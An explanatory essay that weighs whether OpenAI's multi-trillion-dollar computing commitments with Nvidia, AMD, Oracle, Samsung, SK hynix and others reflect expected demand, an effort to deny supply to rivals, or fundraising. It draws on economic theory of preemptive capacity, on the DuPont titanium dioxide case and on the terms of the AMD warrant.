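# Supply denial and fundraising as explanations for OpenAI's computing commitments

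## OpenAI's computing commitments and the dispute over motive

OpenAI is the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Since January 2025 it has announced plans to buy or lease computing capacity worth many times its yearly revenue, in agreements with chip designers, memory makers, cloud companies and data center developers. Some observers take the plans as a sign that OpenAI expects AI to transform the economy soon. Others suspect the company of reserving scarce chips, memory and power so that rivals cannot have them, or of announcing large numbers to keep attracting investment. The dispute depends on what a spending plan reveals about the beliefs of the company that makes it, a question that applies to any business.

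OpenAI's motive can be judged partly by how much the company would lose if its forecast were wrong. A firm that signs a lease it cannot cancel risks money on its forecast, while one that only announces an intention risks little beyond its reputation. Journalists tend to call both "commitments", and totals for OpenAI often combine them.

### The commitments and their size

In November 2025, Bloomberg's *Amazon Inks $38 Billion Deal With OpenAI for Nvidia Chips* put OpenAI's infrastructure commitments at $1.4 trillion. That was about 107 times the company's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion, which was up from $3.7 billion in 2024, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*.

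Revenue has grown a good deal since. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had reached an annualized rate of roughly $50 billion by the end of September, which would lower the ratio to 28. OpenAI still made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion that quarter, so it cannot yet pay for the plans out of sales. Both ratios compare many years of spending with one year of revenue, which makes the burden look heavier than it is. The total has also changed. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI told investors about $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in July.

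The agreements behind these totals vary in legal force. Stargate, the earliest, began as a statement of purpose. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) introduced a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion in American data centers, with the Japanese group SoftBank responsible for financing, while the partners were still finalizing definitive agreements. OpenAI also signed a letter of intent with Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Such a letter states planned terms but normally obliges neither side to buy or deliver, and OpenAI (2025) expected to settle the details in the following weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI’s Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025) reports that the two Korean memory makers signed letters of intent too. OpenAI's (2025) announcement of that partnership gave a production target but no order, and Samsung presented the same number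 as a projection of how far OpenAI's demand might rise.

OpenAI (2025) reported that it had signed a term sheet, an outline of the main terms, with the chip company Broadcom for finished racks of equipment. It also reported older agreements with Broadcom to develop and supply the chips inside the racks.

The deals with Oracle, AMD and Amazon are firmer. OpenAI (2025) valued the Oracle agreement at more than $300 billion over five years, and OpenAI (2025) called the one with AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, a "definitive agreement". OpenAI (2025) described its next deal, with Amazon's cloud business, as a $38 billion commitment. Tom's Hardware reported that the two companies added $100 billion to it in February 2026. But contracts can be flexible too. Oracle's capacity is "up to" 4.5 gigawatts, and OpenAI (2026) said it would start paying for the campus it is leasing in Ohio only as completed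 capacity became available.

Most of the agreements give their size in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts, because data centers are usually measured by how much power they can draw. Memory makers count wafer starts, the number of silicon discs that enter production each month. DRAM is the working memory in computers, phones and servers.

| Date | Partner | Announced size | Legal form | Source |
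|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | Stargate (SoftBank, Oracle, MGX) | $500 billion over four years | Stated intention | OpenAI |
| Jul 2025 | Oracle | Up to 4.5 GW, over $300 billion in five years | Contract | OpenAI |
| Sep 2025 | Nvidia | At least 10 GW | Letter of intent | OpenAI |
| Oct 2025 | Samsung, SK hynix | Target of 900,000 DRAM wafer starts a month | Letters of intent | OpenAI, Reuters |
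| Oct 2025 | AMD | 6 GW | Contract | OpenAI |
| Oct 2025 | Broadcom | 10 GW by the end of 2029 | Term sheet for racks, earlier agreements for chips | OpenAI |
| Nov 2025, Feb 2026 | Amazon | $38 billion over seven years, then $100 billion more over eight | Contract | OpenAI, Tom's Hardware |
| Aug 2026 | SB Energy (Ohio campus) | About 8 GW for 20 years | Lease, with payment on completion | OpenAI |

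Adding up the rows would count the same machines several times. A gigawatt of Nvidia chips needs a gigawatt of data center capacity, perhaps in a building that Oracle is putting up for Stargate, and it contains memory that Samsung or SK hynix may have made. The gigawatt figures also measure different things. In Ohio, the developers plan at least 10 GW of new generation to run 8 GW of computing equipment (NVIDIA, 2026).

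OpenAI's commitments are hard to total because not every announced figure is a purchase. In *OpenAI*, an April 2026 note for the financial data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) counted over $1.15 trillion in obligations, including $350 billion to Broadcom, $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft and $100 billion to Nvidia. But OpenAI and Nvidia stated no purchase price when they announced their letter of intent, and the $100 billion they mentioned was the amount Nvidia intended to invest in OpenAI. Nvidia invested $30 billion in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

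Five weeks later, *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026) gave a total of about $1.2 trillion and noted that the published figures overlap. It listed committed computing of $15 billion for 2026, $35 billion for 2027 and $80 billion for 2028. This schedule is hard to reconcile with the April note, in which the Oracle contract alone costs $60 billion a year from 2027. Outsiders cannot resolve the discrepancy without seeing the contracts.

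The schedule is still more useful than the total because it shows when the forecast has to come true. Rolfes compared the $80 billion scheduled for 2028 with projected revenue of roughly $62 billion for that year, and the gap looked alarming in June. By the end of September, OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about four fifths of the 2028 figure.

### How computing capacity comes to exist

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design processors for AI data centers, but they rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make the advanced ones. In Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works*, Daswin De Silva, a professor at La Trobe University in Australia, says TSMC has "almost a monopoly". Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is DRAM stacked in layers and placed beside the chip to feed it data quickly. In a separate step called advanced packaging, specialized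 plants mount the processor and memory on one base. Server makers then assemble the packages into racks with networking and cooling.

A data center developer has to find land, get permits, put up the building and connect it to electricity, which for the largest sites means new power stations. Somebody has to pay for all of this before the site earns anything. OpenAI mostly rents computing capacity. Axios explained that AI companies signing such deals are buying reserved processing, bandwidth and storage, and seldom the real estate.

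Several of these parts were scarce at the same time in 2025 and 2026. In October 2025 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Nvidia's processors were costly and limited in supply, and that this was one reason large technology companies were developing their own. Packaging had been a bottleneck since the AI boom took off in 2023, and memory ran short from late 2025. Energy and water held back new sites. In August 2026 Nvidia secured land, power and a building shell for its chips in Ohio, which suggests that it had come to see a lack of suitable sites as a limit on its own sales.

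Buyers order computing capacity years ahead because a data center can't run until its slowest part is ready. Community opposition, environmental review or a missing transmission line can add years to a project, according to Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA and OpenAI Forge $100B Alliance to Power the Next AI Revolution* (2025). The Ohio campus, for example, should open its first 0.8 GW in 2028, largely on existing grid equipment, and its last capacity in 2032. Chip and memory factories also take years to build, and their owners want to see demand before they expand. A buyer that waits until it needs the machines has to wait behind earlier orders, and if one part is late, the others go unused. Axios reported that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all order Nvidia chips years in advance, so early ordering does not by itself set OpenAI apart.

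Financing adds to this pressure, because a developer with a tenant under contract can borrow more easily than one without. If lenders doubt that the tenant will last, a supplier may offer vendor financing, in which it funds its customer's purchases through investment, loans or guarantees. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported that Nvidia has agreed to cover up to $105 billion of losses on the Ohio site if OpenAI drops the lease and no other tenant appears.

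An order signed in 2025 rests on a guess about demand in 2028 or later, and small changes in the guess have large effects. A company that must order three years ahead should order about 3.4 times what it uses today if it expects its needs to grow by half each year, 8 times if it expects them to double, and 27 times if it expects them to triple. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled between 2024 and 2025 and, according to the figures Dina collected, almost tripled again in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Orders far larger than present sales are therefore what one would expect from a fast-growing company with long lead times and no hidden purpose, but also from a company that had badly overestimated its growth.

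### Four explanations for the same orders

The supply-denial view is that OpenAI books more computing capacity than it expects to use, to keep it from rivals. The fundraising view is that it announces commitments, or enlarges them, to support its valuation and attract capital. Another explanation is that OpenAI expects transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and wants the machines in place when it arrives. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI expects ordinary sales growth, with more subscribers and business customers, each using more computing.

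OpenAI's own account draws on the last two. It justified the Ohio lease by its "projected long-term needs for frontier training and growing demand for our products", where frontier training means producing the most capable new models. When it announced the Nvidia letter a year earlier, it spoke of models "on the path to deploying superintelligence". Such statements are weak evidence of motive, because a company that wanted to deny its rivals computing power or impress investors would say much the same.

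A commitment can have more than one purpose. The AMD agreement gives OpenAI chips and a warrant to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as purchases grow and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI alongside the enlarged computing deal of February 2026. An executive could sign either agreement for the computing, the money, or both, and also be pleased if a competitor had to wait longer as a result.

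Several motives were probably present, so it is more useful to ask which one, if removed, would have shrunk the commitment most. Suppose a company orders 10 GW. It would have ordered 9 if it had not cared about its rivals, 8 if it had not needed to impress outside investors, and 3 if it had expected flat sales. Expected sales are then the main reason for the order, although the other two motives also increased it.

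This test can mislead when either of two reasons would be nearly enough on its own. A company that expects both booming sales and transformative AI might order nearly as much computing if it lost either belief, so the test would make both look unimportant. The test is also hard to apply to money, because OpenAI runs at a loss. Without investors, the amounts in almost every row of the table would shrink because the company could not pay. That would show that capital was necessary, which nobody disputes. The fundraising explanation is the stronger claim that the wish to attract capital made the plans larger than OpenAI's need for computing would have made them. The answer may also differ from one deal to the next, or between the size OpenAI announced and the size it bound itself to pay for.

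### Reserving early and denying supply

Supply denial is easy to confuse with early reservation, which means booking capacity ahead of need to be sure of having it, regardless of the effect on rivals. For example, a town's only hall has three rooms to let on Saturday mornings. A dance school expects enough pupils for two classes next autumn, so it books two rooms a year ahead. In the summer, a second school wants two rooms and finds only one. The first school has made life harder for a competitor, but this is early reservation because it would have booked the same two rooms if the competitor had never existed. If the first school also books the third room, expecting to leave it empty, to stop the other school from opening there, it is denying supply.

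The second school suffers in both cases, so its complaint about the lack of rooms does not show which case it is in. The difference is how many rooms the first school expected to fill when it booked. An empty room in the autumn is not conclusive either, because the school may have taken the third room as insurance against a rush of pupils, or may just have been too optimistic.

Descriptions of OpenAI's memory agreements are ambiguous in the same way. The technology blog of IEEE ComSoc, an engineers' society, described them as "aimed at locking up" the supply of high-bandwidth memory for Stargate. This could mean securing the memory OpenAI needed or keeping it from other buyers. The blog also cited an estimate that the agreements were worth more than $71 billion to the two Korean companies over four years.

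## The case that OpenAI reserves capacity to keep it from rivals

People who accuse OpenAI of supply denial mostly point to the memory agreements it signed with Samsung and SK hynix in October 2025. The fullest version of the argument is in *Sam Altman's Dirty DRAM Deal* by Tom, a hardware commentator who publishes under his first name and runs the video channel Moore's Law Is Dead. He wanted to explain why a memory kit he had ordered in early November 2025 cost 156% more three weeks later, and he put much of the blame on OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

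### The memory agreements as evidence of intent

Tom first points out that OpenAI signed both agreements on October 1, just hours after press reports had mentioned only exploratory talks. He put the two deals at 40% of the world's DRAM. According to his unnamed industry sources, neither memory maker knew how large the other's deal was or how close the other was to signing. He argues that if they had known, they might have asked for different terms or refused to commit so much of their output.

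In his account, the surprise made the shortage worse because cloud companies, computer makers and OpenAI's competitors could not tell what other deals they had missed, so they bought whatever memory was left. Stocks were already low because buyers had cut their orders over the summer, when American tariffs kept changing and memory kept getting cheaper. Korean manufacturers had also stopped selling old production equipment to budget brands because they feared American retaliation.

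This reveals little about OpenAI's intent, which Tom infers from what the company ordered. He says the deals cover only raw wafers, not yet cut, finished or assigned to a type of memory. OpenAI has no factory that could turn them into usable parts, and Tom expected them to sit in warehouses. He also argues that OpenAI had a motive, because Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google had been catching up with it for 18 months and all needed memory. He concludes that "a primary goal of these deals was to deprive the market", in addition to protecting OpenAI's own supply.

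The secrecy is weak evidence of supply denial because it fits early reservation about as well. A buyer that needed every wafer would also hide that from its two suppliers, since suppliers can charge more when they know how badly a customer needs their product.

The point about raw wafers is more distinctive, but it also has an innocent explanation. A target in wafer starts measures output, so it does not necessarily mean that OpenAI will take delivery of bare silicon. Burch (2026), in *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*, an analysis for Contrary Research, also describes the deals as covering unfinished wafers, but expects Samsung and SK hynix to finish them. She notes that OpenAI can then choose later between high-bandwidth memory and other kinds, which is useful because it does not yet know what its machines will need in 2028.

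The legal form of the agreements is a bigger problem for Tom's argument. OpenAI could not use two letters of intent to stockpile memory, although the market treated them as orders, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM*.

Other writers use similar language but often make a weaker claim. Bizety's *The "Dirty DRAM Deal"*, a technology blog post, speaks of "strategic denial" but mostly describes an effect, which is that Meta, Google and Microsoft would find it harder to expand. Notebookcheck's *Not even gamer DDR5 RAM kits are safe from OpenAI* does allege intent, but it repeats a later claim by Moore's Law Is Dead that OpenAI employees were buying memory kits in shops, so it adds no independent evidence. *Trillion Dollar Handshakes* (2025), by the investment firm Activant Capital, argues that OpenAI's chip deals guarantee it a scarce resource and give Nvidia a stake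 in OpenAI's success. It describes OpenAI reserving supply early and does not suggest that OpenAI wanted its rivals to go without.

Burch raises the possibility that OpenAI is restricting supply on purpose, though only as a hypothetical, and she suspects the target may be the memory in people's phones and laptops rather than rivals' supply. OpenAI earns money by running models in data centers, and it would lose some of that business if customers could run good free models at home. Even the smallest language models need about 14 gigabytes of memory at standard precision, she writes, while iPhones have historically had between 3 and 12. A shortage that kept phones from getting more memory would protect the data center business. Burch starts from an estimate that OpenAI reserved far more memory than its announced sites require, but she calls positioning for future needs the most straightforward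 reading.

### Why a company might buy more than it needs

Economists have studied this kind of behavior since the 1970s and found several ways it can be rational. Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that an established company can keep newcomers out by owning enough capacity to make their entry unprofitable. For example, a ferry company that needs three boats might own five. A newcomer knows that the company could run all five and drive down fares, so it stays away, and the two spare boats go unused. Spence stressed that capacity deters entry partly because the company cannot undo the investment.

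The ferry company's spare boats deter a newcomer only if the company would find it profitable to run them once the newcomer had arrived. Running all five might cost the company more than sharing the route, and a newcomer who understood this would ignore the threat. Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, analyzed how a company's decisions before entry shape what a newcomer expects afterward. *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, a set of AUEB lecture notes, explains how his work corrected Spence's. In Dixit's game, the established company installs capacity, the newcomer sees it and decides whether to enter, and then the companies compete. By that last stage the established company has already paid for its boats, so running another one costs it little more than fuel and crew.

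This theory fits OpenAI's data centers better than its memory commitments. A rival might hesitate to expand if it expected OpenAI to have a lot of finished capacity and to sell AI services cheaply. Stored wafers would not deter rivals this way, and a letter of intent lacks the permanence that Spence thought essential, though the Oracle contract comes closer to it. Long lead times also weaken the theory because they make demand harder to predict. The economist Eric Maskin showed that uncertainty about demand makes deterrence less attractive, since the established company has to install more capacity to be sure that entry would be unprofitable.

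A company can also buy something to keep it from a competitor. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument about patents in 1982. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year. If a newcomer gets a patent for a competing product, competition will lower prices, and the monopolist will earn $40 million a year and the newcomer $35 million. The patent is therefore worth $35 million a year to the newcomer but $60 million to the monopolist, so the monopolist will outbid the newcomer even if it never uses the invention. As Salant (1982) summarized the result in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, even a monopolist that is bad at research has reason to outspend more efficient rivals.

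The logic weakens once the buyer already has competitors. If OpenAI kept capacity from one rival, the others would pick up some of the business that rival lost. Suppose the purchase raised OpenAI's profit by $10 million a year and its other competitors' profits by $15 million. OpenAI would then pay at most $10 million a year for capacity worth $35 million a year to the rival, and the rival would win the auction.

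Capacity also differs from a patent because suppliers can make more of it. Dana and Spier studied a market with two established producers and a newcomer that makes its goods first and then offers them to both. Each producer will pay for the extra profit it can earn from the goods and for the loss it avoids by keeping them from the other. They therefore bid so high that entry can be profitable even for a newcomer with no cost advantage. A memory maker in the same position would have a strong incentive to build another factory and sell its output to whichever buyer was most worried about a rival getting it.

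The economic theory closest to Tom's argument comes from Salop and Scheffman (1983). *Raising Rivals' Costs* pointed out that a company can gain from making its competitors' production more expensive even if none of them goes out of business. Competitors with higher costs produce less, which lets the company raise its price or sell more. The paper listed demand for a necessary input as one way to raise those costs. The company profits at its existing output if its price rises by more than its own average cost.

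Salop and Scheffman went further in a later paper, *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), which described a case in which a company gains from buying an input that it cannot use. Some invented numbers show how this works. A large company makes a product for $10 a unit and sells it for $45. Its small rivals make the same product but need one unit of a scarce input for each unit they make, and only 20 units of the input exist. The rivals buy all 20 for $25 each. Customers want 55 units of the product, so the large company sells the remaining 35 and makes a profit of $1,225.

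The large company now buys 5 units of the input and throws them away. This pushes the input's price up to $30, so the purchase costs $150. But the rivals can now make only 15 units, and the large company takes over the 5 sales they lose, at a profit of $35 each. It earns an extra $175, which leaves it $25 better off after the purchase.

The gain disappears if the input's producers respond to the higher price by making just one more unit. The rivals then lose 4 sales instead of 5, and the input costs $29, so the large company pays $145 for the units it discards and earns only $140 from the sales it gains.

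Salop (2005), in *Anticompetitive Overbuying by Power Buyers*, called this practice "naked overbuying" and considered it unusual. He wrote that companies that overbuy usually use the extra input to make more of their product. Tom's warehouse full of wafers would be naked overbuying. A company that bought too much memory but used all of it would be harder to distinguish from one that was simply growing.

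Salop also warned that overbuying raises the buyer's own costs, so it may not be profitable. The large company in the example avoided this problem because it did not need the input for its own product, but OpenAI needs memory as much as its rivals do. Locking in a price before the shortage began could protect OpenAI, but a letter of intent would not normally lock in a price. The letter also would not cover the memory that Nvidia, AMD and Oracle have to buy for the machines that OpenAI uses.

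### When denial pays

The same reasoning gives a simple test for computing capacity. Suppose that OpenAI books one gigawatt it does not expect to use and leaves it idle, at a cost of *c* after any income from reselling it. Rivals that wanted this capacity find a share *s* of it elsewhere, so they end up short by only 1 − *s* gigawatts. Let *b* be the value of each gigawatt truly denied, added up over all the companies that benefit from a rival's shortage, and let *k* be the share of that value that OpenAI captures. The idle gigawatt then brings OpenAI a benefit of *k* × *b* × (1 − *s*), and denial pays only if

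*k* × *b* × (1 − *s*) > *c*

Suppose an idle gigawatt costs $10 billion, a cautious figure given that the Oracle contract works out to about $13 billion per gigawatt per year if OpenAI uses the full 4.5 GW throughout. If rivals can replace 80% of what they lose, OpenAI has to book five idle gigawatts to leave them one gigawatt short, so that shortfall costs it $50 billion. If OpenAI captures a quarter of the benefit, it gains only if the shortfall is worth more than $200 billion to all the beneficiaries together, about four times OpenAI's annualized revenue in September 2026.

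The table gives the value that a denied gigawatt must exceed under other assumptions, still with a cost of $10 billion.

| Share that rivals replace (*s*) | OpenAI captures all of the benefit | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| 50% | $20 billion | $40 billion | $80 billion |
| 80% | $50 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| 95% | $200 billion | $400 billion | $800 billion |

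The effect on rivals depends heavily on how easily they can find a replacement. A company that cannot get Nvidia's processors can turn to AMD's, or rent the chips that Google designs for itself. Memory is harder to avoid, because all of these processors need it. If OpenAI wanted to deny its rivals one input, memory would be a sensible choice.

Even so, rivals can get memory by outbidding the makers of phones and computers, and manufacturers have been quick to move production toward data centers. Burch reported that Samsung was converting lines for storage chips to DRAM, and that Micron, the American memory maker, was closing its consumer brand to serve larger customers. New factories take longer. SK hynix expected the shortage to last until 2028, but it planned to open an expanded site in February 2027. Rivals might therefore be able to replace only part of the lost memory for a year or two,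 and nearly all of it after that.

OpenAI would also have to share the benefit. If Anthropic ran short of capacity, some of its customers would go to OpenAI and others to Google, so OpenAI would have paid for the whole shortage but received only part of the new business. Burch's version of the argument has the same problem. Phone makers may be easier to outbid than Google, but every company that sells AI from data centers would gain if phones had too little memory. She suggests that other AI companies might be making similar purchases. That would spread the cost, but each company would do better by leaving the purchases to the others.

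Defenders of the supply-denial view can fairly reply that a letter of intent costs almost nothing, so OpenAI may have gotten the effect of a huge order without paying for one. If the letters had cost $100 million for each gigawatt's worth of memory, denial would be profitable once a denied gigawatt was worth more than $2 billion, with the other assumptions unchanged. But a supplier without a firm order can keep selling to anyone, which pushes the share that rivals replace toward 100%. Denial by letter works only if suppliers hold capacity back for OpenAI anyway, or if the announcement sets off the kind of panic that Tom described. Panic buying, however, moves memory toward the buyers with the most money, and several of OpenAI's main rivals are among the richest companies.

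Denial could also be worth its high cost if a short delay did lasting damage to a rival. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues noted in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that in some earlier models, including Gilbert and Newbery's, even the smallest lead lets a company shut out its competitors. If AI development worked like this, keeping a rival short of computing power for six months might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But a company that believed this would probably also expect transformative AI and want to run every machine it could get. It would have little reason to leave capacity idle, so its attempt to deny rivals capacity would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary need.

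Finally, somebody has to pay for the idle capacity. Salop and Scheffman thought that raising rivals' costs was often more attractive than selling below cost, because a company could do it without large financial reserves. They had in mind methods such as lobbying for a product standard that competitors would struggle to meet. Buying gigawatts of computing capacity and not using it is much more expensive. OpenAI depends on investors for its cash, while Google and Meta can draw on the profits of their existing businesses. Salop and Scheffman also acknowledged that their models left out how rivals might respond.

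### What companies in other industries did

The best-known historical case is DuPont, an American chemical company that made titanium dioxide, a white pigment for paint, paper and plastics. *Lumpy Capacity Investment and Disinvestment Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2008) says that DuPont had 40% of the North American market in the early 1970s and began building a plant of twice the normal size to keep its rivals from expanding. The market suited this strategy. *Preemptive Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Ferrara in Italy, puts the price elasticity of demand at −0.3, so a 10% price rise would reduce sales by only about 3%. DuPont was also the only producer with a low-cost process for turning cheap, low-grade ore into pigment.

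The US Federal Trade Commission examined whether DuPont had tried to monopolize the market. Its staff argued that the company had expanded to stop rivals from learning to run large plants, and had made premature and exaggerated announcements of new plants. The FTC (1980) was not persuaded. It found that DuPont's lower costs, its demand forecasts and the savings from a large plant appeared to justify the expansion. It found no evidence that the strategy was unprofitable, and the announcements did not appear misleading. In the commission's view, DuPont wanted to capture future growth and had not planned a temporary burst of output to head off its competitors.

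Both accounts of DuPont may be right, since a company can build a plant that makes sense on its own and still be glad that it discourages others. The commission could not find capacity that DuPont would have had no reason to build except to hurt its rivals, and an accuser of OpenAI would need to find capacity of that kind. OpenAI is also in a weaker position than DuPont was, because it buys most of its computing from suppliers that also serve its competitors, while DuPont had a cost advantage that its rivals would have needed an estimated ten years to match.

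A single famous case doesn't show how often companies behave this way. In *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry* (1987), Lieberman studied investment in 38 chemical product industries and found that established companies rarely built excess capacity to keep newcomers out, and invested in much the same way as the newcomers did. In a companion study of 39 chemical products, *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (1987), he found that established companies in concentrated industries, where a few producers dominate, did invest faster after a newcomer had arrived, but he found little evidence that they had built capacity beforehand as a deterrent.

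Dow Chemical, which had a near-monopoly on magnesium in the United States, was one exception. It acted to deter entry, as Lieberman recounted in *The Magnesium Industry in Transition* (2000). Dow left the industry in 1998.

These studies are a reason to start out somewhat doubtful about supply denial, but not a strong one, because they mostly cover companies that built their own plants in fairly mature industries. OpenAI is ordering scarce inputs in a market that is growing very fast. Cases about inputs are closer to OpenAI's situation, but they are largely accusations. Salop's examples include the claim that the aluminum producer Alcoa bought too much bauxite, or aluminum ore, to make it more expensive for its rivals.

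The research on paper mills is more useful for judging announcements that a company can still abandon. Christensen and Caves (1997), in *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry*, studied why companies in eleven North American paper and pulp industries dropped expansions they had announced. They took into account how confident the investor was at the start, how much it had committed and what news had arrived since. Unexpected announcements by rivals made companies more likely to abandon their projects in the less concentrated industries, but more likely to complete them in the more concentrated ones.

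Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, so the concentrated industries are the better comparison. If the same pattern holds for AI, OpenAI's announcements would have encouraged Google, Meta and Anthropic to go ahead with their own data centers. A large announcement would then be a poor way to hold rivals back, unless OpenAI also took the chips, memory or power they needed.

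Besanko and colleagues reached a compatible result with a mathematical model of two companies that add and remove capacity over time. Races to build were more likely when the companies' products were similar, when capacity wore out quickly and when companies could recover much of its cost by disposing of it. The first two conditions describe AI fairly well, since competing AI models do similar work and chips soon become outdated. In the mathematical model, the race continues until one company pulls ahead in size. Both companies can therefore end up with excess capacity even if neither bought any just to leave it idle.

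## The case that large announcements serve fundraising

OpenAI cannot pay for its plans out of sales, so it has to keep raising money from investors, lenders and suppliers. According to the fundraising explanation, large commitments help it do that. An order for several gigawatts suggests that enormous demand is coming. If investors believe this, they value OpenAI more highly, and the company can raise the same sum by selling a smaller stake. It therefore has a reason to announce more computing capacity than it would plan if it already had the money.

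By the autumn of 2025, OpenAI clearly needed capital. ARY News' *AMD signs AI chip-supply deal with OpenAI* cited media reports that OpenAI had earned about $4.3 billion in the first half of the year and burned $2.5 billion in cash, and added that it was unclear how the company would fund its order from AMD. The fund manager Sean Peche, in *AI Megadeals Are Booming*, saw "lots of commitments, lots of hype, not much cash flow" and wrote that OpenAI expected to burn $115 billion over the next few years. He was also struck that OpenAI and Nvidia had announced a $100 billion deal before settling its details, and that OpenAI announced the AMD deal while those details were still open.

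Other critics worry about suppliers that fund their own customers. In *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*, Kahn (2025) warned that such "circular" deals may give investors an inflated idea of the demand for AI. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Global Securities, told him the deals were emblematic of "bubble-like behavior".

Peche and Goldberg mainly question the suppliers' finances and the prices investors pay. The fundraising explanation claims that OpenAI would have ordered less if it had not needed investors, and neither of them shows this. The AMD agreement is the best place to look for a connection between OpenAI's orders and its need for investors, because AMD had to publish much of the contract.

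### How the AMD agreement could help pay for itself

OpenAI and AMD announced on October 6, 2025, that OpenAI would deploy 6 GW of AMD's processors. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, OpenAI is obligated to buy only the first gigawatt. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price. It covers 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, or $1.6 million for all of them.

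OpenAI earns these shares in batches. The first vests once AMD has delivered the first gigawatt, and the last only when purchases reach 6 GW. Vesting also requires AMD's share price to reach a series of targets, ending at $600. OpenAI must then meet technical and commercial conditions before it can exercise the warrant, which expires in October 2030. AMD left the vesting schedule out of the public copy, so outsiders do not know how many shares each gigawatt would release.

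AMD's shares closed at $164.67 on the last trading day before the announcement, according to RTTNews' *AMD Stock Soars Over 26% After Announcing AI Infrastructure Deal With OpenAI* (2025). Sun (2025) reported in *AMD Stock Soars Almost 24% on Deal with OpenAI* that they closed at $203.71 on the day of the announcement, and AMD's market value rose by $63.36 billion, its largest one-day gain. The table shows what 160 million shares are worth at several prices.

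| AMD share price | Date or condition | Value of 160 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| $164.67 | Last close before the announcement | $26.3 billion |
| $203.71 | Close on October 6, 2025 | $32.6 billion |
| About $484 | Close on November 3, 2026 | $77.4 billion |
| $600 | Highest price target | $96.0 billion |

The announcement added $6.2 billion in a day to the paper value of the shares OpenAI might receive. OpenAI could not collect any of that gain at the time, and it cannot receive all 160 million shares unless the share price reaches $600.

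OpenAI and AMD have not published the price of the chips. *OpenAI Strengthens Ties With AMD*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expected $100 billion in sales from OpenAI and the other customers it would attract. If that figure covers the whole agreement, OpenAI's chips would cost less than $100 billion, and shares worth $96 billion would cover nearly all of that cost or exceed it. Buildings and electricity would cost extra.

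AMD's existing shareholders would bear the cost, since they would own a smaller part of the company. But at $600 a share, their holdings would be worth about $979 billion, compared with $267 billion before the announcement. AMD gives up the most when its shares have done best, which makes the warrant easy for AMD to offer in order to win a customer.

The warrant is less useful for raising cash quickly. OpenAI must fund the first gigawatt before it gets any shares, and with limited exceptions it cannot sell the warrant to outsiders in the meantime. The warrant resembles a rebate, and the two companies agreed to treat it as a sales discount for tax purposes. The contract describes it as "a material inducement" to sign and as an incentive for OpenAI to make substantial purchases. This is direct evidence that financial terms could have made the order larger, although any volume discount is meant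 to encourage larger purchases.

None of OpenAI's warrant shares had vested by September 26, 2026, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026), but AMD had begun shipping the processors for the first gigawatt. Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares* reported that AMD's share price had passed the warrant's highest target, but the shares can't vest until OpenAI has taken AMD's chips. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that in November the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD capacity over six years, about a thirteenth of the announced 6 GW. The agreement might also help OpenAI's shares vest, because the warrant counts purchases made through authorized third parties.

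### From one announcement to the next

Together, the critics' points describe a loop in which OpenAI announces a purchase and the supplier's shares rise. The supplier can then raise capital more cheaply and pass some of it to OpenAI as investment or credit, which lets OpenAI announce another purchase.

The rise in AMD's shares is well documented. Axios' *OpenAI delivers Midas touch to AMD as AI economy booms* (2025) noted that shares in the online retail companies Shopify and Etsy had also jumped a week earlier, when OpenAI announced a shopping feature. Neither company was selling chips to OpenAI, so investors seemed to be rewarding any association with it. If so, the warrant let OpenAI keep part of the value its name had created.

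The claim that the higher share price then lowers the supplier's cost of capital is mostly an inference. After a 24% rise, a company can raise the same sum by issuing about a fifth fewer shares. But AMD does not appear to have needed cheaper capital. In its report for the second quarter of 2026, AMD said it had generated $5.3 billion in cash from operations in six months and spent $221 million buying back its own shares. The higher share price mattered to OpenAI mainly because AMD had promised to pay OpenAI in shares.

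Suppliers have passed capital and credit on to OpenAI, as Nvidia did with its investment and its guarantee for the Ohio campus. Kahn reported that startups had often paid as much as 15% interest to finance data centers, while a company like Microsoft might pay 6% to 9%. With Nvidia's backing, OpenAI and the cloud company CoreWeave could borrow at closer to Microsoft's rate. On a $10 billion loan, a drop from 15% to 9% would save $600 million a year. Goldberg compared Nvidia's backing to asking one's parents to co-sign a mortgage.

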